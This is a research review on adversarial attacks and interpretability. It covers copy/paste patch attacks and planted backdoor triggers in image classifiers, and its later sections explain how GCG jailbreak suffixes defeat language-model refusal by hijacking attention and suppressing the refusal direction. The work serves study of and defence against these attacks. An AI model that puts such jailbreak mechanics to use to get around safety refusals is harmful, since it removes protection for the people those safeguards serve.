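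The relabelling experiment, in which networks learned correct classes from perturbations alone, does not settle whether attacks work through interference. In the pentagon, the input changes that lead to class 1, averaged over attacks from each of the other four classes, are proportional to 0.31, 1, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The side effects partly cancel, and class 1's own input rises most. A new network could therefore learn something true about class 1 from these perturbations, even though the individual attack from class 0 worked mostly through interference.

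Nakkiran's attacks, which fool one network but not others of the same design, are easier to explain by interference. Networks trained from different initial weights can arrange the same features differently, so an attacker can exploit an overlap that only one of them has.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, and they allow for other causes. Gorton and Lewis think it might be the primary cause. Shi and colleagues agree with the narrower claim and consider it unresolved how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks. A decisive experiment would widen every layer of an image classifier while keeping the training data and the learned features the same. The network should become harder to fool if interference is the main cause, but widening should make little difference if the cause is the fragile patterns themselves. Stevinson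 and colleagues saw little difference when they widened the last layer.

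## Attacks built from recognisable features as a way to study a network

Researchers usually explain an attack by starting from the altered picture and looking inside the network for the cause of the error. Some instead use attacks to find out which features a network connects with which answers, including connections nobody intended. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, searched for patterns that push a photograph classifier towards a chosen class. They found the stripes of a barber's pole for "barbershop", which is sensible, and a particular type of skin for "bikini", a bias that an accuracy test could easily miss.

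Pixel noise is a poor tool for studying a network. A PGD perturbation shows that the network can get one photograph wrong, but nobody can look at the noise and predict the next error. Casper and colleagues wanted attacks that people can describe and that work on many photographs and under many viewing conditions, so that the description applies to more than one picture. They took the idea from the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eyespots that stun predators. The eyespots work on many observers against many backgrounds and are easy to describe.

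Feature-level attacks are visible, so they exceed the small limit on changes that defines an ordinary adversarial example. A large coloured object and invisible noise might both make a network mistake a bee for a fly, but for unrelated reasons. Findings about feature-level attacks therefore don't necessarily explain why PGD succeeds.

### From a patch to a statement that can fail

Casper and colleagues' five-step method starts with BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures from lists of numbers. Changing numbers in one of its middle layers alters shapes and colours in the picture, whereas changing pixels directly mostly produces noise.

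1. Generate a small picture and paste it as a square patch into a random photograph of the source class, such as "bee", at a random position. The patch covers a sixteenth of the photograph.
2. Blur, rotate, recolour or otherwise distort the patch, so that it can't depend on exact pixel values.
3. Adjust the generator's numbers to raise the score of the target class, such as "fly", and repeat with other photographs, positions and distortions.
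4. Have a person look at several finished patches and state what they share.
5. Paste a natural picture of that thing into photographs of the source class and check whether the classifier makes the predicted mistake.

The fifth step is the copy/paste attack. The first three amount to a minimisation. Write $u$ for the change to the generator's numbers, and $A(x,u,t,l)$ for photograph $x$ with the patch pasted at position $l$ under distortion $t$. The search minimises

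$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[L\left(f, A(x,u,t,l), y_{\text{target}}\right) + R\right].$$

In the basic version, $R$ only penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages noise.

A patch could succeed trivially by showing a fly. Casper and colleagues therefore offer a longer version with three terms that disguise the patch:

$$R = \lambda_1 TV + \lambda_2 L_{\text{fake}} + \lambda_3 H - \lambda_4 L_{\text{target}}.$$

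Here $TV$ is the penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. $L_{\text{fake}}$ is large when BigGAN's discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, classifies the patch as generated. $H$ is large when a classifier given only the patch spreads its probability over many classes. $L_{\text{target}}$ is large when that classifier gives the target class a low probability, so subtracting this term favours patches that don't look like the target. Together, the last three terms favour a patch that looks real and resembles a specific class other than the target.

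The disguise is imperfect. One patch designed to make the network output "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane, a wading bird, and the network classified the full-size patch as a crane. But the patch's colouring also resembled a pufferfish's, which may have mattered more once the patch was small.

The patches are much more effective than ordinary pictures of the target. When Casper and colleagues pasted in shrunken photographs of the target class, the network's average confidence in that class was only 0.0024. They also printed the ten best of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The average confidence in the target class was 0.31, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. This is good evidence that the patches are robust. But a patch so much stronger than a real picture might work because of fine detail that the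 person describing it overlooks, which raises a question about the fourth step.

### The bee and the traffic light

The patches that made a ResNet50 classify bees as flies showed coloured circles. Casper and colleagues inferred that the network classifies a bee together with colourful balls as a fly. A traffic light also has coloured circles, so they pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

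The natural traffic light can't contain any hidden detail that the optimisation may have put into the patch. The concept was also stated before the test, so the prediction could have failed. For both reasons, the test is better evidence than a probe reading that changes along with the answer. The disguise terms were off for this experiment, but this matters little because a traffic light doesn't look like a fly, regardless of how the patches looked.

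It is less clear how often the mistake occurs. Casper and colleagues present only the six of 50 source-class photographs in which confidence in the target rose most, so the results aren't a success rate. For most of their attacks they also tried up to ten natural pictures, which gives a wrong description several chances to succeed by luck. They call the evaluation a proof of concept.

Further experiments could test the description more precisely. A pasted traffic light includes a dark box and perhaps a pole and some sky, any of which might affect the network's output. Pasting in a traffic light with its lamps painted grey, and then coloured balls without a traffic light, would show whether the circles cause the error.

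The circles seem to depend on the source image being a bee. When Casper and colleagues made patches to get traffic lights classified as flies, the patches looked different from those made for bees. They also generated pictures to maximise the "fly" score without any source photograph, and found little in them that resembled a traffic light. For Indian and African elephants, their attacks suggested pasting in something blue, but pictures generated for the two classes alone did not. Searching from a particular source class can evidently reveal combinations that pictures generated for a single class leave out.

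But the finding covers only one of the 999,000 ordered pairs of source and target classes in a 1,000-class classifier. Knowing how a traffic light affects the classification of bees does almost nothing to explain how the network recognises flies in ordinary photographs.

### Earlier pastes, and words that fool CLIP

Copy/paste attacks began as a test of other ways to interpret networks. For *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter and co-workers ran a million training photographs through GoogLeNet and took the activation at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a flat map with similar ones close together. For each region of the map, they generated an image that would produce the region's average activation. The map helped them see why adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale can change the network's answer to "great white shark".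 The map covers only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, so it can miss features that rarely appear there.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas described neurons by logical combinations of concepts, such as "A or B but not C". The weight from a neuron to a class indicates which answers should change when a picture activates that neuron. They built pictures by hand to cause these changes, and did the same with sentences for a language model. Some pictures designed for a ResNet-18 caused the same error in three other architectures trained on the same scene dataset, so those errors probably come from the training data.

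*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) points out that their method fits a formula only to a neuron's highest activations, which leaves out much of what the neuron does. A paste that works probably produces such a high activation, so it tests the formula in the range where the fit was already good and reveals little about the weaker activations that most pictures cause.

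CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "A photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reports neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name or symbol. If the network treats the two alike, writing the name of a different class on an object should change the classification. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times gets 95.5% for "iPod" and 0.2% for "meerkat".

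The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that a handwritten note reading "iPod" is enough to make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. Several dollar signs over a poodle activated a finance neuron, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. The explanation here predicts many similar errors, because an attacker can write the name of any class on any object. Someone who wanted to know what the object was would get a wrong answer, though it is debatable whether all of these count as errors, since a caption that mentions an iPod does fit a picture containing that word.

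### Searching without a person

Finding copy/paste attacks by hand takes time, and the results may reflect the searcher's expectations. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduces SNAFUE, a method that automates the search. It first makes ten synthetic patches with the image generator, as before. It then passes these patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the network, and uses cosine similarity to compare the patches' activations with those of the pictures in the last layer before the class scores.

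SNAFUE takes the 300 most similar natural pictures as candidates, excluding any for which the target is among the network's ten most likely classes. It pastes each candidate at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten candidates that most increase the network's confidence in the target. A person is involved only at the end, to describe what those ten have in common.

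SNAFUE found working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet copy/paste attacks known to Casper and colleagues, as well as many new attacks. Adding a cat to an image of an envelope tends to make the network classify the image as "carton", and adding a young child to a tandem bicycle produces "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute these two errors to biased training data. They suspect that other errors, such as black-and-white birds acting as evidence for killer whales, come from the network's own representations.

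They next ran the search for every ImageNet class against the five classes that the network most often confused with it. Of the resulting 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% made the network classify at least half of the source photographs as the target. For comparison, they cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way, and 10.4% of those met the same standard. A natural patch that the network does not classify as the target was thus about two thirds as likely to succeed as a piece of the target.

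The search did much worse between unrelated classes. Casper and colleagues tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten kinds of traffic object, because a self-driving car that made this mistake about a pedestrian's clothes could overlook the pedestrian. Only one natural patch in 1,000 succeeded on at least half of the photographs, although the synthetic patches that the search started from usually did. SNAFUE may have missed better pictures, or its collection may not have contained them. The synthetic patches may also have worked through something no natural picture shows, in which case any name a person gave them would have been wrong. Two patches can produce similar activations in one layer without sharing the detail that causes the error.

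SNAFUE's search also favours errors that people can describe, because it uses coherent generated images and ordinary photographs and ends with a person putting the error into words. A long list of such errors is therefore no evidence that people could describe most of a network's errors.

### Errors planted on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in an ordinary network, so it is hard to tell how many an attack-based search misses. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting errors themselves. They relabelled a few training photographs so that a ResNet50 learned to give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared. Of the twelve triggers, four were small pasted patches, such as a smiley face; four were natural objects, such as a fork, which produced the answer "cicada"; and four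 were styles applied to the whole picture, such as elephant skin.

They first tested 16 saliency tools on pictures that already contained a patch trigger. Most struggled to outperform a simple edge detector at locating the trigger.

The main test used nine tools that generate or select pictures meant to reveal the triggers, without having access to them. For each tool, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. People did not score above 50% with any tool. The generator-based attacks and SNAFUE were among the best. TABOR, which was designed to recover planted triggers, failed. So did Fourier feature visualisation, which generates a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Pictures for neurons inside the network helped less than pictures for the target class's output.

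None of the tools worked for the style triggers, even though these caused the wrong answer 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 31% to 43% for the natural objects. A network can evidently have a very reliable error, with a visible cause, that all of these searches miss.

Casper and colleagues warn that real errors may be harder to find than planted ones, because planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong association. They also hesitate to treat failure on twelve triggers as proof that a tool is useless. They designed the benchmark to exclude features that people can't interpret.

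A later contest used the same network, with four more triggers that the organisers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the entrants' guesses.

| Method | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
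| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |

Some of the errors are reasonable. Any network trained on photographs may well treat boxing gloves as evidence for a punching bag, and a barrel looks rather like a drum. A search for features that raise a class's score will find sensible associations as well as faulty ones.

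The two methods that found all four triggers both compared the altered network with a clean one. RFLA-Gen2, an improved version of the generator-based attack, uses differences between the two networks' predictions. TextCAVs turns a word into a concept activation vector by translating CLIP's representation of the word into the network's activation space. It then lists the words to which the altered network is more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet classifier is. Comparing with a clean network is a good way to isolate a planted error, but it would not isolate a natural error that both networks share.

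RFLA-Gen2 also beat the earlier record of 49% on the original triggers, but the styles remained elusive.

### Combining a neuron's unrelated meanings

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, begin with a description, whereas the attacks discussed so far begin with an optimised patch and end with a description. They measure how a neuron affects CLIP's final representation through the later attention layers, and find that one direction $r_n$ captures most of this effect. Because CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, they can write that direction as a weighted sum of the representations of a few words. The words are often unrelated, such as "yacht" and "cabriolet" for one neuron.

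To make CLIP confuse a source class with a target, they take the difference $v$ between the representations of the target's name and the source's name. They pick 100 neurons whose directions are most closely aligned with $v$, and score every word $j$ by

$$w_j = \sum_n \gamma_{j,n}\,(v \cdot r_n),$$

where $\gamma_{j,n}$ is the weight of the word in the description of neuron $n$. Suppose a neuron pushes towards "automobile" over "horse" by 0.2, and "yacht" has a weight of 0.5 in its description. The neuron then adds 0.1 to the score of "yacht", and a picture of a horse near a yacht becomes a candidate attack.

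A language model writes descriptions that combine the source class with high-scoring words, and an image generator turns them into pictures. Gandelsman and colleagues removed by hand any picture that showed the target or failed to show the source. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that CLIP classified as the target when choosing between the two classes. The controls use random neurons, the effect of switching a neuron off, or the words closest to $v$.

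| Source → target | Random neurons | Switching neurons off | Closest words | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The full method did best in every case, most clearly for dogs and deer. For birds and frogs, the advantage was small compared with the variation between the three runs. The neuron descriptions therefore contain information about which unrelated objects mislead CLIP, and Gandelsman and colleagues propose using such attacks to compare interpretation methods. But most of the pictures did not fool CLIP. One reason the researchers suggest is that neurons affect one another, so a bird or frog in the picture might keep a neuron from responding as its description predicts.

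The experiment resembles interference between overlapping features, except that here the features have names. To show that the attack causes errors through the chosen neurons, researchers would have to reset those neurons on the images where the attack succeeded and check whether the correct answer returned. The descriptions also cover a narrow part of the network's behaviour, since each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

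### Attacks defined on concepts and rules

An attacker can also choose the concepts beforehand and make them part of the attack's goal. *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks* (Schneider and Apruzzese, 2022) takes the activations of a network's upper layers, which encode meaningful concepts, shifts them towards those of a picture from another class, and reconstructs a picture from the result. Depending on the attacker's limits, the new picture differs subtly from the original or looks like a forged member of the other class. A forgery may also fool people, which is part of the purpose. But the correct answer may have changed too, in which case the network's new answer is not a mistake.

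*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept" differently, to mean the identity of an object, which it represents as a distribution of pictures. The attack generates new pictures of the same object with a different pose, viewpoint or background until the classifier fails. This can reveal which views of an object make the classifier fail, but it doesn't identify a concept inside the network that causes the failure.

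Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose attacking rules. One rule might be that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. To break this rule, they attach linear probes for "red" and "octagonal" to a trained network and look for a small perturbation after which the probes still detect both properties but the network no longer classifies the image as a stop sign.

PGD needs a smooth quantity to work on, so they use fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. In one version, "and" multiplies two values and "not" subtracts a value from one. With readings $r$ for "red", $o$ for "octagonal" and $s$ for "stop sign", the truth of the rule is

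$$1 - r\,o\,(1-s).$$

Suppose the original readings are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, which makes the rule 0.96 true. An attack that lowers only "stop sign" to 0.1 reduces the rule's truth to 0.27. If the attack also lowers "red" to 0.1, the rule is 0.92 true. Both would count as successes for an ordinary attack, although in the second case the network's answer is consistent with what the probes detect.

The reverse rule, that a stop sign must have eight corners, can expose a fault that ordinary attacks miss because the predicted class doesn't change. The network may still classify a perturbed picture as a stop sign even though the probe no longer detects an octagon in it.

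Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the class outputs that break a rule are a subset of those an ordinary attack accepts. They expect this to make the search more efficient and the results more useful for retraining, but offer these benefits as hypotheses in a short position paper. A smaller set of acceptable results could also make the search harder, and they think fooling a concept reading is probably easier than breaking the logic that connects it to the answer.

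*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) gives an algorithm for a closely related attack on models that predict named concepts as well as a class. The algorithm runs PGD against the class and checks after each step whether a concept prediction is about to change. If so, it cancels or reverses the pixel changes that push the prediction in that direction. The final image looks the same as the original and produces the same concept predictions but a different class, so checking the predicted concepts would not reveal the error.

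## What adversarial prompts do inside a language model

An attack on a photograph changes every pixel a little. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can only swap tokens or add new ones, not change them slightly. Attacks on prompts therefore have no equivalent of the small distance from the original that image attacks stay within. The attacked prompt usually looks quite different from the original, but it has to make the same request.

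The error is also different, because the model answers a request it should refuse. Adversarial prompts are often called jailbreaks. Some are readable and may wrap the request in a role-play or put it among harmless tasks. Others append a suffix, a short string of gibberish that a search algorithm assembled. The best-known algorithm is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and others published in 2023. Unlike a readable prompt, a gibberish suffix gives the reader no clue to why it might work.

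It is also harder to judge whether an adversarial prompt has succeeded than whether a classifier has chosen the wrong label. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) check each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and separately have another model rate it as safe or unsafe. Such ratings can be misleading. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) read the answers to one type of attack and found that the model had often just repeated the harmful question.

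### The refusal direction

A language model computes an activation for every token at every layer, and a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat software adds a few fixed template tokens after the user's text to mark where the request ends and the answer begins. The first word of the answer depends on the activation at the last of these tokens, so most studies examine activations there.

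The refusal direction is the difference between two averages. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes it from a set $\mathcal{R}$ of requests the model refused and a set $\mathcal{N}$ of requests it answered:

$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{R}} h(x) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{N}} h(x).$$

The refusal reading of a new prompt is the projection of its activation onto this direction, $r^\top h(x) / \|r\|$. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with an average of $(3, 1)$ for refused requests and $(1, 1)$ for answered ones. Then $r = (2, 0)$, and the reading is the first coordinate. A harmful request at $(2.8, 0.5)$ has a reading of 2.8, close to the refused average of 3. If a suffix moves it to $(1.2, 1.5)$, the reading falls to 1.2, close to the answered average of 1.

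Many studies instead report the cosine similarity between $h(x)$ and $r$, which can be misleading. If a suffix moved the same request's activation to $(2.8, 3.0)$, the cosine would fall from 0.98 to 0.68 because the activation had grown in another direction, even though its projection onto $r$ had not changed.

The idea comes from Arditi and colleagues, who compared harmful requests with harmless ones rather than refused requests with answered ones. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and computed the averages from 128 requests of each kind. Each combination of layer and template position gives a candidate direction, and they kept the one that changed refusals most effectively while disturbing other behaviour least.

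When they then removed the direction from the activations, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests that had not been used to find the direction. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request to list the benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

This is stronger causal evidence than any of the image studies provides for a named concept such as "sphere". It is less clear that "refusal" is the right name for the direction. The yoga answer both declines and argues that yoga is harmful, which we might expect if the direction represented danger and refusal followed from that. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their name describes what the direction does, and that the direction might stand for "harm", "danger" or nothing that people can easily name.

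### Several directions, and harm apart from refusal

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the main later findings that complicate the earlier account. Wollschläger and others (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal, so mixtures of a few basic directions control it too. Zhao and others (2025) extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Their interventions indicated that the two work separately, so a model can still represent a request as harmful when an attack stops it from refusing.

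Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is unclear or beyond their abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differ, with those for safety-related kinds closer to one another than to the rest. Yet pushing activations along any of them had much the same effect: more refusals of bad requests came with more refusals of good ones. Results from sparse autoencoders suggest this is because the different kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while features specific to each kind shape how the model words its refusal.

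So a single direction can be enough to control refusal without being the only thing that represents it. The separation of harm from refusal matters more for explaining attacks, because a drop in a single measurement might mean either that the attack disguised the request or that the model still represented the request as harmful and answered anyway.

### What attacks do to the readings

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery compared 25 types of attack, readable and gibberish, on 352 harmful requests. They used four chat models: Vicuna 13B and 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For comparison, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words, so the resulting direction is less likely to capture a difference in wording.

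They call the result a harmfulness direction. But they took it from the end of the instruction, as Arditi and colleagues did, and adding it made the models refuse harmless questions, so it may well be much the same as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. Aware of this problem, they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over every token of the request. The pattern was similar, though weaker in all the models except MPT 7B.

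For a harmful question without an attack, the reading started low and rose steeply towards the end of the question. With a successful attack, the reading at the end was much lower in most of the models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and considerably smaller in MPT 7B.

Attacks that lowered the reading more did not necessarily succeed more often. Those that placed the request among unrelated writing tasks lowered it most but were not the most successful. In Qwen, one role-play attack succeeded on 96.88% of requests although it lowered the reading comparatively little. Ball and her co-authors think this suggests that attacks may also succeed in other ways, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

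I don't think the mismatch is strong evidence against a causal role. If a model refuses whenever the reading exceeds some threshold, an attack only needs to bring the reading below that threshold, and lowering it further has no effect. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that each drop in the reading makes the model more likely to answer.

Earlier work by Zou and others found that Vicuna could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests under two successful types of attack. This result and the fall in the harmfulness reading could both be right, though they seem to conflict, if the studies measured different things, one closer to harm and the other closer to refusal. Measuring both of Zhao's directions on the same attacked prompts would help settle this.

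In a second experiment, Ball and her co-authors did intervene on the model's activations. For each type of attack, they averaged the change it makes to the activation to get one vector per type. The vectors all pointed in partly the same direction, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Some of this similarity could be trivial, since every attack adds text to the request. They therefore subtracted each vector from the activations while the model processed attacks that had previously succeeded, including attacks of other types than the one that produced the vector.

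| Share of attacks that still succeeded | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After subtracting an attack vector (range over vectors) | 0–13% | 0–14% | 0–0.4% | 0–11% |
| After subtracting a random vector | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

The vector from the gibberish suffixes stopped every tested attack, including the readable ones, in the three models where it could be computed. In the reverse test, adding the vectors to plain harmful requests produced harmful answers in 27% to 93% of cases, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

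These results suggest that different attacks have an effective component in common. They don't quite show that subtracting the vector undoes the attack. If the vectors point away from refusal, subtracting one pushes the activation towards refusal, which can make a model refuse even a harmless question about yoga. Subtracting the same vectors on harmless requests would show how much of the subtraction's success comes from reversing the attack and how much from making the model refuse in general.

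### Attention in the last tokens before the answer

Arditi and colleagues studied how a gibberish suffix lowers the refusal reading, using one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests in three versions: unchanged, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The refusal reading stayed high with the random strings, but with the suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

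Arditi and colleagues then examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. Each attention head selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. At the last token, these eight heads normally draw on the request. With the suffix present, they drew mostly on the suffix and contributed less to the refusal direction. The researchers observed this but did not test it by intervention, and they avoid generalising from a single suffix.

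Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested the same idea on a much larger scale. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B and combined each with 741 harmful instructions, which gave almost 900,000 attacked prompts. They checked the main findings on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B with 100 suffixes each.

When researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all of the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to the answer's later tokens only occasionally made an attack fail. To check whether the suffix matters only because it gets the model to open with a word of agreement, the researchers repeated the test with answers that already began that way. For most suffixes, blocking the path to the template tokens still made more than 60% of the attacks fail.

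They also ran the test in the other direction, copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the run of a successful attack into the run of a failed attack on the same request. Across 300 such pairs, most of the failed attacks then succeeded. These are the same two intervention tests as for the lemon and the tomato, but here they act on everything that attention brought to a few tokens rather than on a named concept.

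To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues use a dominance score. Let $Y$ be the total that attention adds to the last template token at some layer, and $Y_T$ the portion that comes from a stretch of text $T$. The score is

$$D_T = \frac{Y_T \cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

The scores of all the parts add up to 1. If the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$, the request $(0.5, -1)$ and everything else $(0.5, 0)$, then $Y = (4, 0)$ and the scores are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125.

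GCG suffixes scored more than one and a half times as high as any of five other kinds of added text, including random strings, instructions about style and handwritten attacks. In successful attacks, the request itself contributed very little in the upper half of the network.

This offers a simple explanation for the fall in the refusal reading. If the last tokens receive almost nothing from the request, they receive little sign that it is harmful. The model can still answer the request, presumably because the tokens of the answer can draw on it once the answer has begun without a refusal. This explanation fits the finding that changing only a few tokens before the answer is usually enough.

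It applies to gibberish suffixes, though, and may not apply to other attacks. The handwritten attacks had much lower dominance scores but could still succeed, so if they also lower the refusal reading, they must do it in some other way. The score also measures only how much the suffix contributes. Ben-Tov and colleagues list the direction of that contribution, and its relation to the refusal direction, as open questions.

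### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Some suffixes work on many more instructions than others. Ben-Tov and colleagues made each suffix for a single harmful instruction, yet most worked on more than 2% of the others, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Across 350 suffixes, the share of instructions a suffix worked on had a rank correlation of 0.55 with its dominance score at the layer where the relation was strongest. The relation persisted among attacks that the model refused, so a high score isn't just a by-product of the model agreeing to answer.

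An intervention supports the link. Weakening the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the prompt to the template tokens, without using the suffix's location, reduced the success rate of a set of attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24% across the three models. However, a rank correlation of 0.55 leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the refusal direction to ask what else might predict transfer. For each of four models they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. This gave 990,000 combinations per model. They considered three properties:

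- the refusal reading of the request before adding the suffix
- the push, which is how far the suffix lowers that reading
- the orthogonal shift, which is how far it moves the activation in all other directions

In the two-dimensional example, the suffix that moved the request from $(2.8, 0.5)$ to $(1.2, 1.5)$ has a push of 1.6 and an orthogonal shift of 1.0. The table shows a regression that uses all three properties to predict whether a combination succeeds. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of success when a property rises by one standard deviation.

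| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal reading of the request | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Share of variance explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

For Qwen, the coefficient of 3.05 means that a push one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds of success by about 21. If a combination with average values had a 5% chance of success, the larger push would raise it to about 53%. The push was the strongest predictor in every model except Vicuna, where the request's own reading was a stronger predictor. The orthogonal shift had a small effect whose sign differed between models.

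A suffix made for one request was only slightly more likely to work on another if the two had similar meanings, and similarity in meaning explained less than 5% of the variance in every model.

The push is a good predictor of whether an attack succeeds, but Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measure it just before the model answers, on the same combination of request and suffix whose success they predict. Finding that successful suffixes lower the refusal reading at that point adds little to knowing that they succeed, and it doesn't explain why a suffix made for one request lowers the reading for another. The dominance score comes closer to explaining this, since a suffix that crowds out one request should crowd out others. Measuring dominance and the push on the same suffixes would show whether greater dominance produces a larger push.

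In one intervention, they rephrased each request in ten ways to test whether versions with a higher refusal reading were harder to attack. They were, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. Both are statistically significant but correspond to only about 1% and 3% of the variation.

Suffixes made for Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen more often than the reverse, and the same properties predicted which ones would. Suffixes made for Qwen succeeded on Llama 3.2 too rarely for any coefficient to be significant. For image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues traced transfer to similarities in how networks arrange their features. The language-model study doesn't show whether a suffix succeeds on two models for the same reason, because it computes a separate refusal direction for each model.

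### Breaking the change down into features

A refusal direction summarises a whole set of possible changes in one number. Two studies from 2026 look for finer parts.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, draw a graph of the model's computation for one prompt. The nodes are mostly features from transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that rewrite what part of a layer computes as a sum of a few features. An edge from feature $i$ to feature $j$ has a weight

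$$w_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial a_i}\, a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of the first feature and $u_j$ the input to the second. It estimates how much $i$ contributes to $j$ on this prompt. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the path's strength. A path with weights 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 has a strength of 0.04. If an attack reduces the middle weight to 0.1, the strength falls to 0.01, a relative change of 75%.

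Wagle and colleagues paired 30 attack prompts with harmless ones and ran them on Llama-2-7B-chat. Four of the attacks succeeded. They call the average relative change over the 20 strongest paths "rerouting", and it correlated with attack success at 0.461 (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.722). Neither the number of features an attack suppressed nor the number it newly activated correlated significantly with success. They conclude that attacks bypass the model's safety features without switching them off.

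That is possible, but four successes are weak evidence for it. One of the four answers opens by describing the model as responsible and ethical, and counts as a success because of what follows. Each attack is also paired with a harmless request, on a topic such as cooking, so the differences between their graphs reflect both the harmful content and the attack. Pairing each attack with the same harmful request in plain words would separate the two effects.

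The method did badly in their own further tests. In each of the four successful attacks, they switched off the three newly activated features with the largest increase, but the model never went back to refusing. Those three features accounted for about 15% of the total new activation. On 500 more pairs, in which the harmless prompt was about an unrelated topic, the two graphs had no paths in common and the rerouting measure was exactly zero every time.

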